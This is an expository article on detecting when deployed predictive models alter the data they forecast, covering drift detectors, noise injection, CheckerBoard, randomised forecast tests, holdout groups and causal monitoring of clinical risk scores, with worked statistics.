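Software engineers usually look for drift because they expect it to harm their models, so many drift detectors monitor a model's performance. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys a range of them. But drift and error do not always rise together. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) describes earlier research in which drift added noise to the data but did not change which model was best. In that case, updating the model after a correct alarm could make it worse.

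When a system makes outcomes easier to predict, drift rises as error falls. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues tested two popular drift detectors in this situation in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). They simulated streams of 100,000 cases drawn from 200 clusters, where each case had a single feature between −1 and 1 and a label of 0 or 1. Whenever the model predicted a cluster's label correctly, that cluster became more likely to produce future cases.

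One of their models predicted 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. At first, both labels occurred on both sides of zero. The feedback gradually filled the positive side with 1s and the negative side with 0s. The rule never changed, but it became more accurate because the data came to match it.

The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the lowest error rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate climbs well above it. It missed the model's effect in every scenario because the error did not rise. A falling error lowers the rate that DDM uses for later comparisons. If people then returned to their old, more varied habits, the error would rise, and DDM might raise an alarm only then.

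ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a stretch of recent values and checks whether the older and newer ones have different averages. With the same simple model, it reliably detected the drift at all but the weakest setting. Neither detector was reliable with a model that guessed at random, but this is little evidence of how well the detectors work, because random guesses cause no drift in the simulation.

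Gower-Winter and colleagues used ADWIN to detect changes in features. Engineers can also apply it to a model's errors, as *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) does. ADWIN compares averages, so what it can detect depends on its input. If journey times narrow around an unchanged average of 30 minutes, ADWIN is likely to miss the change when given the times themselves, but it could detect the change when given their squared differences from 30.

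Even when ADWIN detects a change, it does not show whether the model caused it. Barboza (2026) notes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift do not specify which part of the process has changed. In his simulations, drifts with different causes left different patterns in the data. Such patterns could suggest a cause, but he already knew the causes in those experiments.

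### The thermostat problem

Checking whether outcomes vary with the system's actions can be a very poor way to find the cause when the system holds the outcome steady. Economists often illustrate this problem with a thermostat. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, applied the image to the American central bank, comparing inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one.

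Suppose a navigation service diverts drivers to side roads whenever the main road begins to fill up. It diverts many on busy days and few on quiet ones, and the main road takes about 30 minutes either way. Because the diversions keep the journey time steady, their number has almost no correlation with it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they have no effect.

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulated controller. The outcome was the sum of the controller's action and a randomly varying disturbance, and the controller continually adjusted its action to bring the outcome back to a fixed target. This reduced the outcome's standard deviation to about 1/23 of the disturbance's, removing more than 99 per cent of the variance. Yet the correlation between action and outcome was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between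 action and disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affected the action only through the outcome.

More data would not solve the problem, because good control itself removes the correlation. Recording the disturbance can help. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through the example of a householder who sets the heating or cooling each morning according to the outside temperature, with small mistakes.

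Suppose the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the mistakes and other indoor fluctuations each have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The correlation between cooling and indoor temperature is then only −0.07. But a regression that includes both cooling and outside temperature recovers their true effects, which are equal and opposite.

This works because the householder makes mistakes. The cooling differs slightly between equally warm days, so the analyst can see how that difference affects the indoor temperature. Without these mistakes, the cooling would follow the outside temperature exactly and no regression could separate their effects. In the traffic example, the analyst would need to know how many drivers set out each day, and the service would have to divert different numbers of them on days with equal demand.

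Deliberately varying the system's actions is more dependable. For example, an operator could switch off diversions on randomly chosen days and check whether journey times become more spread out again. Gower-Winter and colleagues use deliberate variation in their detection procedure, CheckerBoard, and so does *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which tests whether predictions affect outcomes.

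## Randomised tests that tie the change to the system

If an operator switches off diversions on randomly chosen days, then apart from the diversions, those days differ from the others only by chance. Any difference in the spread of journey times is due to either the diversions or chance, and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The same logic applies if the operator leaves the diversions on and randomises the forecasts instead.

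### Adding noise to the forecasts

Switching a model off is often impractical. In a large search engine, many models feed into each other, and it may be unclear how the rest should behave without one of them. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) propose that the operator leave the model on, add a little random noise to each forecast before publishing it, and check whether the model's later forecasts vary with the noise.

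Their example is a model that rates how newsworthy each search result is. It has learned from old records that newsworthy results attract many clicks. If the search engine gives more prominence to results with high ratings, those results attract more clicks, and their ratings rise again. An analyst can't detect this loop by comparing today's ratings with tomorrow's, because the two would be similar even without it. But the noise comes from a random number generator and is unrelated to the results. If tomorrow's ratings depend on today's noise, publishing the ratings must have changed the data the model uses.

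To measure this, the analyst fits a straight line that relates the next forecasts to the noise. Its slope is

β = covariance of the next forecast with the noise ÷ variance of the noise.

A slope of 0.1 means that raising a published forecast by one unit raises the next forecast by a tenth of a unit. If the n cases are independent, the standard error of the slope is about

s / (σ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and s is the standard deviation of the next forecasts. The analyst can make s smaller by first subtracting whatever the current forecast already predicts about the next one.

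In simulations by Wager and colleagues, the forecasts had a natural spread of 0.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and there were 100,000 cases. The standard error is about 0.5/(0.25 × 316) = 0.006, so any slope further than about 0.012 from zero is significant. If the operator tolerates noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.016, and it takes 625,000 cases to bring it back to 0.006.

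These forecasts were in log-odds, the logarithm of an event's odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). On this scale, adding noise of 0.25 raises a forecast of 50 per cent to 56 per cent, or one of 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, which few users would notice.

Real feedback is rarely linear. A search engine might feature only results that score above a cut-off, for example, which would make the feedback jump at that point. Wager and colleagues also fit flexible curves that allow for a jump, but the analyst has to know where the jump would be. In six simulated examples, including one with no feedback, the fitted curves were close to the true ones. The method cannot detect feedback that moves every forecast by the same amount, because it works by comparing forecasts that received different noise.

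They also ran a pilot with a classifier from a working search engine, which was about to become more closely connected to other models. They took about 100,000 real logged records, used half to fit the classifier, and added artificial feedback to the other half using about six rules. A typical rule raised a feature by a random amount if it was already high and the published forecast was above zero. With noise of only 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends on the published forecast alone. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback in realistic data, but it doesn't show whether the search engine itself had any feedback.

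The formula for the standard error covers one step from a forecast to the next. If a company keeps retraining and redeploying its model, each round of data depends on the models before it, and ordinary formulas may no longer apply. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proved a central limit theorem for this setting in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. Analysts can use it to calculate confidence intervals and test hypotheses.

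### Alternating the labels

Noise injection follows the same cases from one period to the next. Forecasts can also change which cases turn up. For example, a bank that approves a certain kind of loan may attract more applicants who want one. CheckerBoard, the procedure that Gower-Winter and colleagues designed to detect performative drift, looks for changes of this kind. For a bank that labels applicants as likely to repay or likely to default, it would work as follows:

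1. Divide the range of one feature, such as income, into regions. Label everyone in one region "will repay" and everyone in the next "will default", ignoring the model.
2. After a fixed number of applicants, 1,000 in most of the experiments, swap the labels.
3. Within each stretch between swaps, compare the first 100 applicants with the last 100. Record how much more common correctly labelled applicants have become, and do the same for incorrectly labelled ones.
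4. After many stretches, use a rank test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

If correct labels attract similar applicants, correctly labelled cases become more common during each period. The swaps help rule out other explanations, since a region that grows because local incomes are rising should keep growing whichever label it has.

The researchers tested CheckerBoard on their simulated streams, with 50 runs of 100,000 cases for each setting. It usually detected strong feedback, and longer stretches helped it detect weaker feedback because the effect had more time to build up. It also worked when there were sudden changes from other causes, unless they came more often than the swaps. A slower change can make its results wrong if a cluster of cases drifts from one region into the next before a stretch ends.

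When the simulations contained no feedback, CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but at their significance level of 1 per cent, with one test for each of the two labels, a well-calibrated procedure would raise a false alarm in at most about 2 per cent of runs. A company that checked 50 harmless systems might wrongly suspect as many as ten of them, instead of one. Often only one of the two tests gave the false alarm. Requiring a positive result from both would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss systems that affect only one kind of case.

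CheckerBoard also failed on very unbalanced data. The researchers added artificial feedback to three real datasets. CheckerBoard detected it almost perfectly in records of water quality and loans, except when the feedback was very weak, but never detected it in records of credit card fraud. Only 0.172 per cent of those transactions were fraudulent, so most windows of 100 transactions contained no fraud.

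A more serious weakness is that CheckerBoard can miss feedback when the model has already changed its environment. In one experiment, CheckerBoard shared the stream with the simple model that predicted 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. When CheckerBoard labelled every case, it detected the feedback in every run. When the model handled a quarter of the cases, the detection rate fell to 58 per cent, though narrower regions restored it to 100 per cent. When the model handled half, the rate fell to 4 per cent, and narrower regions raised it only to 12 per cent.

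The data soon came to match the model's rule and then stopped changing. CheckerBoard tests for changes during each stretch, so it can miss a system that finished narrowing its environment before the test began. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with CheckerBoard in full control and gradually handing cases over to the model.

### Assigning forecasts at random

A company can also test whether forecasts affect outcomes before it deploys a model. *Actions Have Consequences* describes a procedure for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). A coin toss gives each case a forecast of 0 or 1, and people respond to that forecast as they would to a real one. The analyst then compares how often the event happens in each group, using a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions.

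The coin toss is necessary because a good model gives different forecasts to different people. If borrowers with unfavourable forecasts default more often, the forecasts may have harmed them, or the model may have correctly predicted who would default. When forecasts are assigned at random, borrowers with favourable and unfavourable forecasts are alike at the start.

*Actions Have Consequences* also gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. Let α₀ and α₁ be the rates at which the event happens after each forecast, and let S be their sum. At the 5 per cent significance level,

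N = 3.84 × (2S − S²) / (2(α₁ − α₀)²).

If the rates are 0.30 and 0.35, S is 0.65 and the formula gives 3.84 × 0.8775/0.005, or about 674 cases. If they are 0.30 and 0.31, it gives about 16,300, because a difference one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many cases.

A test with this number of cases, which the paper calls the minimum needed, would miss the effect about half the time. The formula gives the number at which a typical result falls exactly at the threshold for significance, so about half of actual results would fall below it by chance. To detect the effect 80 per cent of the time, the analyst needs about 2.04 times as many cases.

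| Outcome rates after the two forecasts | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 46 | 94 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,380 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 |

Public records of randomly assigned forecasts are hard to find, so the paper's case study instead uses data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that recommended items at random to some visitors for a week in 2019. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues released the data in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020). The case study treats an item's position on the page, left or right, as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks on men's clothing (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect on clicks on women's clothing (p = 0.87).

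The effect on men's clothing was roughly six extra clicks per 10,000 displays, given the click rate of about 0.5 per cent that Saito and colleagues report. OPAB found the effect in 52 per cent of repeated samples of 100,000 from these data, but in only 9 per cent of samples of 10,000. The study shows how much data it takes to detect such a small effect. It doesn't show that forecasts influence shoppers, because an item's position is not a forecast.

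A positive result from OPAB also does not show that outcomes have become more uniform. If a forecast raises the rate of an event from 30 to 35 per cent, the variance rises from 0.21 to about 0.23, so outcomes become less uniform. To find out whether feedback has improved a system's score, the analyst has to work out how the response to the forecast affects its error.

### From feedback to squared error

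Return to the property website and its estimated prices. Let y₀ be the price at which a home would sell without an estimate, and suppose that publishing the estimate f moves the price a fraction a of the way towards it. The sale price is then y = y₀ + a(f − y₀), and the error is

y − f = (1 − a)(y₀ − f).

Every error shrinks by the same proportion, so the mean squared error is (1 − a)² times what it would have been. If a is 0.2, the mean squared error falls to 0.8² = 64 per cent of its original level, even though the website publishes exactly the same estimates.

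| Fraction moved (a) | Squared error left | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |

The 28 per cent reduction in variance that Malik and Manzoor calculated for Zillow follows the same rule, with a = 0.15. Both parts of the error shrink (the residual variance and the squared gap between the forecast and the true average), so the effect is the same whether the original estimates were good or bad.

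To measure a, the website can add noise to its estimates and the analyst can regress sale prices, instead of the next estimates, on the noise. The slope is a. Suppose prices vary around the estimates with a standard deviation of $10,000, the noise has a standard deviation of $2,000, and there are 100,000 sales. The standard error of the slope is then 10,000/(2,000 × √100,000), or about 0.016. A slope of 0.20 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.23, which would mean that feedback has removed between 31 and 41 per cent of the squared error. The noise adds less than 3 per cent to the squared error of the published estimates.

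This calculation assumes that all sellers respond to the same degree. Suppose instead that a fifth of sellers copy the estimate and the others ignore it. The slope is still 0.20, because the average response is the same, but the squared error falls by only 20 per cent, because four-fifths of the errors are unchanged. If sellers' responses range from ignoring the estimate to copying it, and don't depend on how unusual their homes are, a slope of 0.20 implies a reduction in squared error of between 20 and 36 per cent.

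The analyst can narrow this range by measuring how far prices end up from the original estimates, before the noise. The average squared distance grows in proportion to the square of the noise, and the rate of growth is the average of a². That is 0.04 if everyone moves a fifth of the way, but 0.20 if a fifth of sellers copy exactly. The share of squared error that remains is

1 − 2 × (average of a) + (average of a²),

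which gives 0.64 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

This takes more noise than measuring the slope. With 100,000 sales, noise of $2,000 would barely distinguish the two cases, but noise of $4,000 would do so easily. The noise also has to vary in size. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random, which Wager and colleagues suggest some operators might prefer, would not work here because the square of the noise would always be the same, leaving the analyst nothing to compare.

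For yes-or-no events, the rule of (1 − a)² applies only to the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, the forecast is 90 per cent, and a is 0.2. Publishing the forecast raises the chance to 74 per cent. The squared gap falls by 36 per cent, from 0.04 to 0.0256, but the variance of the outcome falls only from 0.21 to 0.1924. Their sum, the total squared error, falls by 13 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.218. If the forecast had pulled the chance towards 50 per cent, the variance would have risen.

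### When only the spread changes

A forecast can also make outcomes more uniform without moving their average. In the two-target unit test that Krueger and colleagues designed, a forecast above 0.5 for one number, y₂, removes the variance of the other, y₁, at the next step. Both numbers always average zero. If an analyst adds noise to the forecasts for y₂ and regresses the next values of y₁ on that noise, the expected slope is therefore exactly zero, and the regression won't reveal the effect however much data the analyst collects.

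Relating the squared errors to the noise solves this problem. The honest forecast for y₁ is zero, so its squared error is y₁². This error averages 1 when the noise leaves the forecast for y₂ at or below 0.5, and is zero when the noise pushes that forecast above 0.5. The table shows the result for a learner that always forecasts zero before the noise is added.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Forecasts pushed above 0.5 | Slope for y₁ | Slope for the squared error on y₁ | Standard error of that slope (10,000 steps) |
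|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0 | −0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 0 | −0.48 | 0.03 |

With noise of 0.25, the slope for the squared error is almost four standard errors below zero, so the analyst would very probably detect the effect. With noise of 0.1, the forecasts never get near 0.5 and the analyst would see no effect. Noise injection shows only how people respond to forecasts close to the current ones, and they may respond quite differently to larger changes.

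The analyst must also measure the error against a forecast without the noise. Noise makes a published forecast less accurate whether or not anyone responds to it, so an error measured against the published forecast would mix that loss of accuracy with the effect of any response.

OPAB can also miss changes in spread, because it compares overall rates. Suppose that, without forecasts, cooking fans and football fans each click on cooking videos half the time. After a forecast that they will click on cooking, the cooking fans do so 90 per cent of the time and the football fans, irritated by the suggestion, 10 per cent. The overall rate stays at 50 per cent, so OPAB detects no effect. But if the service can tell the two groups apart, its lowest possible squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. *Actions Have Consequences* acknowledges that OPAB can show that forecasts affect outcomes but can't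 show that they don't. In this example, comparing the rates within each group would reveal the effect.

Another approach is to assign people at random to receive forecasts or not, and compare the variances of the two groups' outcomes. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) explains that a treatment that raised everyone's outcome by the same amount would move the average and leave the variance unchanged. Unequal variances therefore mean that the treatment affects people differently. A forecast that pulls people towards it has this effect because it raises outcomes that would have been below it and lowers those that would have been above. Equal variances don't prove that everyone responds alike, because opposite effects on the spread can cancel out.

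*Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a trial in which doctors had cooled half of 1,900 unconscious survivors of cardiac arrest to 33°C and kept the others close to normal temperature. Average survival over six months did not differ significantly between the groups, but the standard deviation of survival times differed by 0.87 days (p < 0.01). Boileau and colleagues consider this difference too small to affect treatment, but it shows that a variance test can detect an effect that a comparison of averages misses.

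The method is useful when nobody has recorded what makes people respond differently. In simulations where the data lacked that characteristic, three of the four estimators detected the varied responses more than 80 per cent of the time with only 250 patients, while a method that relied on recorded characteristics almost never did.

### Holdout groups

Comparing a holdout group, which receives no forecasts, with everyone else shows the system's whole effect, including responses that a little noise would never trigger. This comparison also works after the system has settled, when CheckerBoard loses its power. People who join the holdout group after years of using the system may keep their old habits, so the cleanest group is people the system never influenced.

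Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, developed this idea for medical risk scores. Their main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin cuts the risk by more than a third, so women with high scores who take it develop pre-eclampsia less often than they would have without it, and a model retrained on their records would underestimate the danger. The researchers therefore propose giving some randomly chosen women no score, leaving their doctors to follow the usual guidelines, and retraining the model on those women alone.

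Women who received a score but no aspirin are not a substitute, since doctors chose not to treat them, usually because of their low scores. Records of who took aspirin may not solve the problem either, because it is hard to tell how much the score influenced each decision.

A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate for everyone else but leaves more women without a score in the meantime. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6 per cent, for a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years. Part of this estimate rests on synthetic data because they had no access to the original patient data. A second method gave 13,300 women, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). They advise erring towards a larger group, because the harm can rise faster when the group is too small. In larger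 populations, the best holdout group is a smaller share of the total.

They chose this size for retraining the model, but it would also be large enough to detect a change in spread. For a measurement that follows a bell curve, such as blood pressure, comparing the 10,300 women with the rest would detect a 4 per cent difference in variance about 80 per cent of the time.

### When the holdout group is not isolated

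A holdout group shows what would have happened without the system only if the system does not affect the group. Interference occurs when the system's effects on people outside the group spill over into it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors who use a risk score may learn how it behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. On a property website, a home without an estimate may still sell at a price influenced by its neighbours' estimates.

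Interference usually hides part of the effect. Suppose a website's estimates reduce the variance of prices by 36 per cent among homes that display them, and spillovers reduce it by 15 per cent among homes that don't. The variance will then be only about 25 per cent lower in the first group than in the second, because 0.64/0.85 is about 0.75.

The bias can also go the other way. If a navigation service sends its users down side roads, drivers in the holdout group who normally take those roads may get stuck in unpredictable jams. Their journey times then vary more, so the service appears to have reduced the variation in its users' journey times by more than it did.

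One remedy is cluster randomisation, which randomises whole groups whose members affect each other. In the medical example, some doctors would see only patients with scores and others only patients without scores. This works only if the doctors don't carry lessons from one period into the next. For a navigation service, the natural group is a city, because drivers in one city rarely cause jams in another.

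Randomising whole cities makes the experiment much smaller. If a service operates in 20 cities with 10,000 drivers each, it has 20 units to randomise instead of 200,000. The number of units limits how strong the evidence can be. With three treated cities and three untreated ones, there are only 20 ways to choose the treated three, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

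Cities also differ a great deal, which makes a modest change hard to see. Suppose the analyst uses the natural logarithm of the variance, as in earlier comparisons, and it has a standard deviation of 0.3 across cities. With ten treated and ten untreated cities, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.13, so a 10 per cent fall in variance, which is 0.105 on the log scale, would be easy to miss. But if the analyst also measured each city before the launch, and the changes since then have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error drops to 0.022 and the same fall is almost five standard errors from zero. An operator planning such an experiment should therefore start collecting data well before the launch.

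The operator can also switch the system on and off at random within each city, for instance by day. Each city then serves as its own comparison, and all its drivers receive the same treatment at the same time. But effects can carry over from one day to the next. A driver who discovers a side road on Monday may take it again on Tuesday, when the system is off. Excluding data from a period just after each switch reduces this problem.

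A gap of a few days would not help if the system has changed people's tastes over several months. A viewer who has watched nothing but cooking videos since spring will probably watch them on a day without recommendations too. Daily switching suits quick effects such as traffic jams, but measuring slow changes in taste requires comparing separate groups of people or cities for months.

### The cost of deliberately worse forecasts

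Each of these tests gives some people a worse forecast than they could have had, or none at all. For example, in the data that Saito and colleagues released from a shopping website, random recommendations attracted clicks on men's clothing 0.51 per cent of the time, compared with 0.67 per cent for the site's usual algorithm. For women's clothing, the figures were 0.48 and 0.64 per cent. Random choice reduced clicks by about a quarter on the displays it affected. It was used for only about a tenth of all displays, so the site lost about 2.5 per cent of its clicks overall.

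Adding less noise does less harm, but it still harms some people. If the property website adds $2,000 to a home's estimate and a is 0.2, the buyer pays $400 more on average, and if it subtracts $2,000, the seller receives $400 less. The gains and losses cancel out across the market, but not for each household. When a forecast triggers a decision, such as refusing a loan, a small amount of noise changes the result only for people close to the cut-off, but the change may be large for them.

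CheckerBoard and OPAB are much more demanding, because a random yes-or-no forecast is wrong about half the time, however obvious the right answer is. An operator using OPAB would have to give random forecasts to about 66,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect in the table above. A bank that used CheckerBoard to study fraud would have to approve many transactions it believed were fraudulent. No hospital could assign forecasts of death at random and let doctors withdraw treatment based on them. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that operators need another method where deliberate misclassification is unethical or infeasible.

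A holdout group avoids false forecasts, but its members miss any benefit from the system. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find this easier to justify when the outcome is not life-threatening and existing practice already works fairly well, as with tooth decay. They also argue that having no holdout group can be less ethical, because errors in the updated score then affect the whole population instead of a small part of it. In their analysis, if every patient must have a score, doctors will have to use scores well short of the best possible.

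## Monitoring when the forecasts cannot be randomised

If a hospital can neither randomise its risk scores nor keep a holdout group, it has to judge its model from patients whose doctors saw the forecasts. In those records, a successful warning can look like a mistake. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and 40 per cent of them would return under standard care. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for 700 of them, which halves those patients' risk. Only 24 per cent of the 1,000 then return, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk, when in fact the appointments reduced it.

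The hospital needs the 40 per cent figure to measure what the appointments changed, but it never sees what would have happened to the 700 patients if they had not been given appointments. Causal monitoring estimates these outcomes from the records, using assumptions about how doctors decide whom to treat.

### Patients who received standard care

The other 300 patients are not a fair comparison group because, like the women who received a score but no aspirin, they are healthier than the rest. The table divides the flagged patients into frail and robust.

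| | Patients | Would return under standard care | Received standard care | Returned, of those on standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 500 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Robust | 500 | 20% | 250 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 300 | 80 |

Only 27 per cent of the patients on standard care returned. The analyst can correct this figure with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was rare among people like them. Standard care went to one in ten frail patients and half the robust ones, so each frail patient who received it counts ten times and each robust patient twice. The weighted total is 400 returns among 1,000 patients, or 40 per cent.

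The correction also affects the measured change in spread. Outcome variance was 0.18 with the appointments and would have been 0.24 without them. An analyst who used the uncorrected 27 per cent would estimate the variance without appointments at 0.20 and miss more than three-quarters of the fall. Even the corrected fall measures the effect of the appointments, some of which doctors might have arranged without the model. To isolate the model's effect, the hospital would also need to know how doctors decided on appointments before they had the scores.

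Weighting works only if conditional exchangeability and positivity both hold. Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, doctors' choices are unrelated to who would have returned. This fails if, for example, doctors notice which patients live alone and the records don't show it. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment.

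Positivity fails when doctors follow a model too closely. In the earlier example, doctors withdrew treatment from every patient with a forecast 90 per cent chance of dying. Weighting could not then show that only 60 per cent would have died with full treatment, because none of them received it.

### Monitoring without weights

Weights are also hard to keep up to date, because doctors' trust in a model changes with experience. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid weights by monitoring only patients on standard care and comparing outcomes with predictions among patients with the same predicted risk. Among patients given a 30 per cent risk, for example, the analyst checks whether about 30 per cent have the event. These data may include few high-risk patients, but that alone doesn't bias the comparison.

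This method requires either conditional exchangeability or a constant selection bias. Suppose 30 per cent of patients with a certain forecast would fall ill under standard care, but doctors treat those who look unwell, so only 25 per cent of untreated patients fall ill. If the true rate later rises to 40 per cent and the bias stays the same, the rate among untreated patients rises to 35 per cent. The analyst underestimates both rates but still measures the ten-point rise correctly. If doctors also change how they choose whom to treat at the same time, the bias no longer cancels out. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this reduced the chance of detecting a real change by 30 per cent.

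They use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which essentially adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes from every possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit. The limit controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, so the hospital can check the chart after every patient. If the hospital also retrains the model, it has to use separate patients for retraining and monitoring. Otherwise, past outcomes would influence the forecasts that the monitor is testing.

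Simulations showed how doctors' trust in a model can delay an alarm. The simulated doctors either ignored the forecasts, treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and nearly nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, greater trust delayed detection substantially, because those patients were mostly missing from the standard-care data. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

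Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later if the model kept updating. After a small change, fewer than half the runs produced an alarm, often because the model had adapted before enough evidence built up. Such adaptation is reassuring if the hospital only wants accurate forecasts, but it means that a lack of alarms for a frequently retrained model is weak evidence that patients' outcomes have stayed the same.

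The paper's motivating example is TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often. The test on real data, however, concerned nausea and vomiting after surgery. Feng and colleagues trained a model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 from a San Francisco registry of 2,434 patients. They ran the monitor over later records as if the model were in use, counting patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. With the false alarm rate set at 20 per cent, the chart gave an alarm in late 2020, and the change appeared to have begun in May.

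The department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not distinguish between these causes. The case shows that the method can detect drift in hospital data, but it does not test drift caused by a model, because no doctor had acted on the model's forecasts.

### Bias, delay and the choice of measure

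A hospital also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three definitions of failure for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. In the example, doctors either schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one.

| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions needed with ordinary records | Main drawback |
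|---|---|---|
| Share of "will return" and "won't return" forecasts that are correct, across all patients | Exchangeability and positivity | Can miss a problem confined to one group |
| The same shares within chosen groups | Exchangeability and positivity | The hospital must choose the groups and collect data on each in advance |
| Whether forecasts are too extreme for any group | Exchangeability | Harder to interpret, and a small group can trigger an alarm |

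The first two methods use weights, so the hospital must first spend time learning how doctors respond to the deployed model. The last method needs no weights, so it skips this step. If the hospital can randomise the appointments instead of the forecasts, it knows the weights in advance and exchangeability holds by design.

The researchers simulated a sudden rise in risk after 500 patients. They varied its size, whether it affected patients with or without an appointment, and whether it affected everyone, a group the monitor was tracking, or a group it had not been set up to track. Every method had a false alarm limit of 10 per cent over 4,000 patients.

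A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for everyone, but only because the appointments had made the warnings look less accurate before the risk rose. In other settings it was among the slowest. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for extreme forecasts was consistently the best at detecting the change. Because this check is so sensitive, though, an alarm may mean only that the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

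Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the problem affected patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the problem affected those who didn't. Doctors already left most patients on standard care, so randomisation gave some of them appointments and left fewer patients in whom a problem with standard care could be detected. Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on which group the hospital expects the problem to affect.

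These results come from simulations in which treatment was the only source of bias. Feng and colleagues list others that a real hospital might face. Patients may leave a hospital whose model they distrust, insurers may pay according to predicted risk, and emergency staff may be more willing to readmit someone the model has flagged. That willingness makes the predicted readmission more likely to happen, while a helpful appointment makes it less likely, so the two effects could partly hide each other.

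### When old records reveal the effect

The hospital methods rely on doctors treating similar patients differently. In many systems, the forecast is a fixed function of the recorded characteristics, or features, so cases with the same features always get the same forecast. No regression can separate the forecast's effect from that of the features. The same problem arises with a householder who sets the cooling without any mistakes.

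Suppose a property website estimates every home at $3,000 per square metre, and homes sell for $2,900 per square metre on average. Buyers may be ignoring the estimate. Or they might pay $2,800 without it, and the estimate moves prices halfway to $3,000. Both explanations predict the same average price for a home of any size, so data from more sales would not help decide between them.

A change of model can help distinguish the two cases. If the website raises its estimates to $3,200 per square metre, prices should stay at $2,900 in the first case and rise to $3,000 in the second. But the analyst has to assume that the market did not move at the same time. This assumption is more plausible if the website changed its model in only some cities.

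Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which records from a single model can be enough:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, like the noise that Wager and colleagues add.
- The forecasts take only a few values. If the website rounds its estimates to the nearest $50,000, two almost identical homes may show $300,000 and $350,000. If prices jump by $10,000 at the rounding line, the estimate has moved them by a fifth of the difference.
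- The model is more complex than the real link between features and outcomes. If prices would naturally rise in a straight line with floor area but the estimates follow a curve, a matching curve in the prices must come from the estimates.

The last situation is the hardest to rely on, since prices might curve for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. In all three situations, the analyst needs to know which forecast each person saw. A company that keeps features and outcomes but overwrites its old forecasts loses this evidence, and can reconstruct the forecasts only if it has the exact version of the model and the data the model used at the time.

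Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that repeated interactions can also provide the missing variation. Let x be what a user watches in a given week, and u what the platform recommends. In their model,

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ and uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

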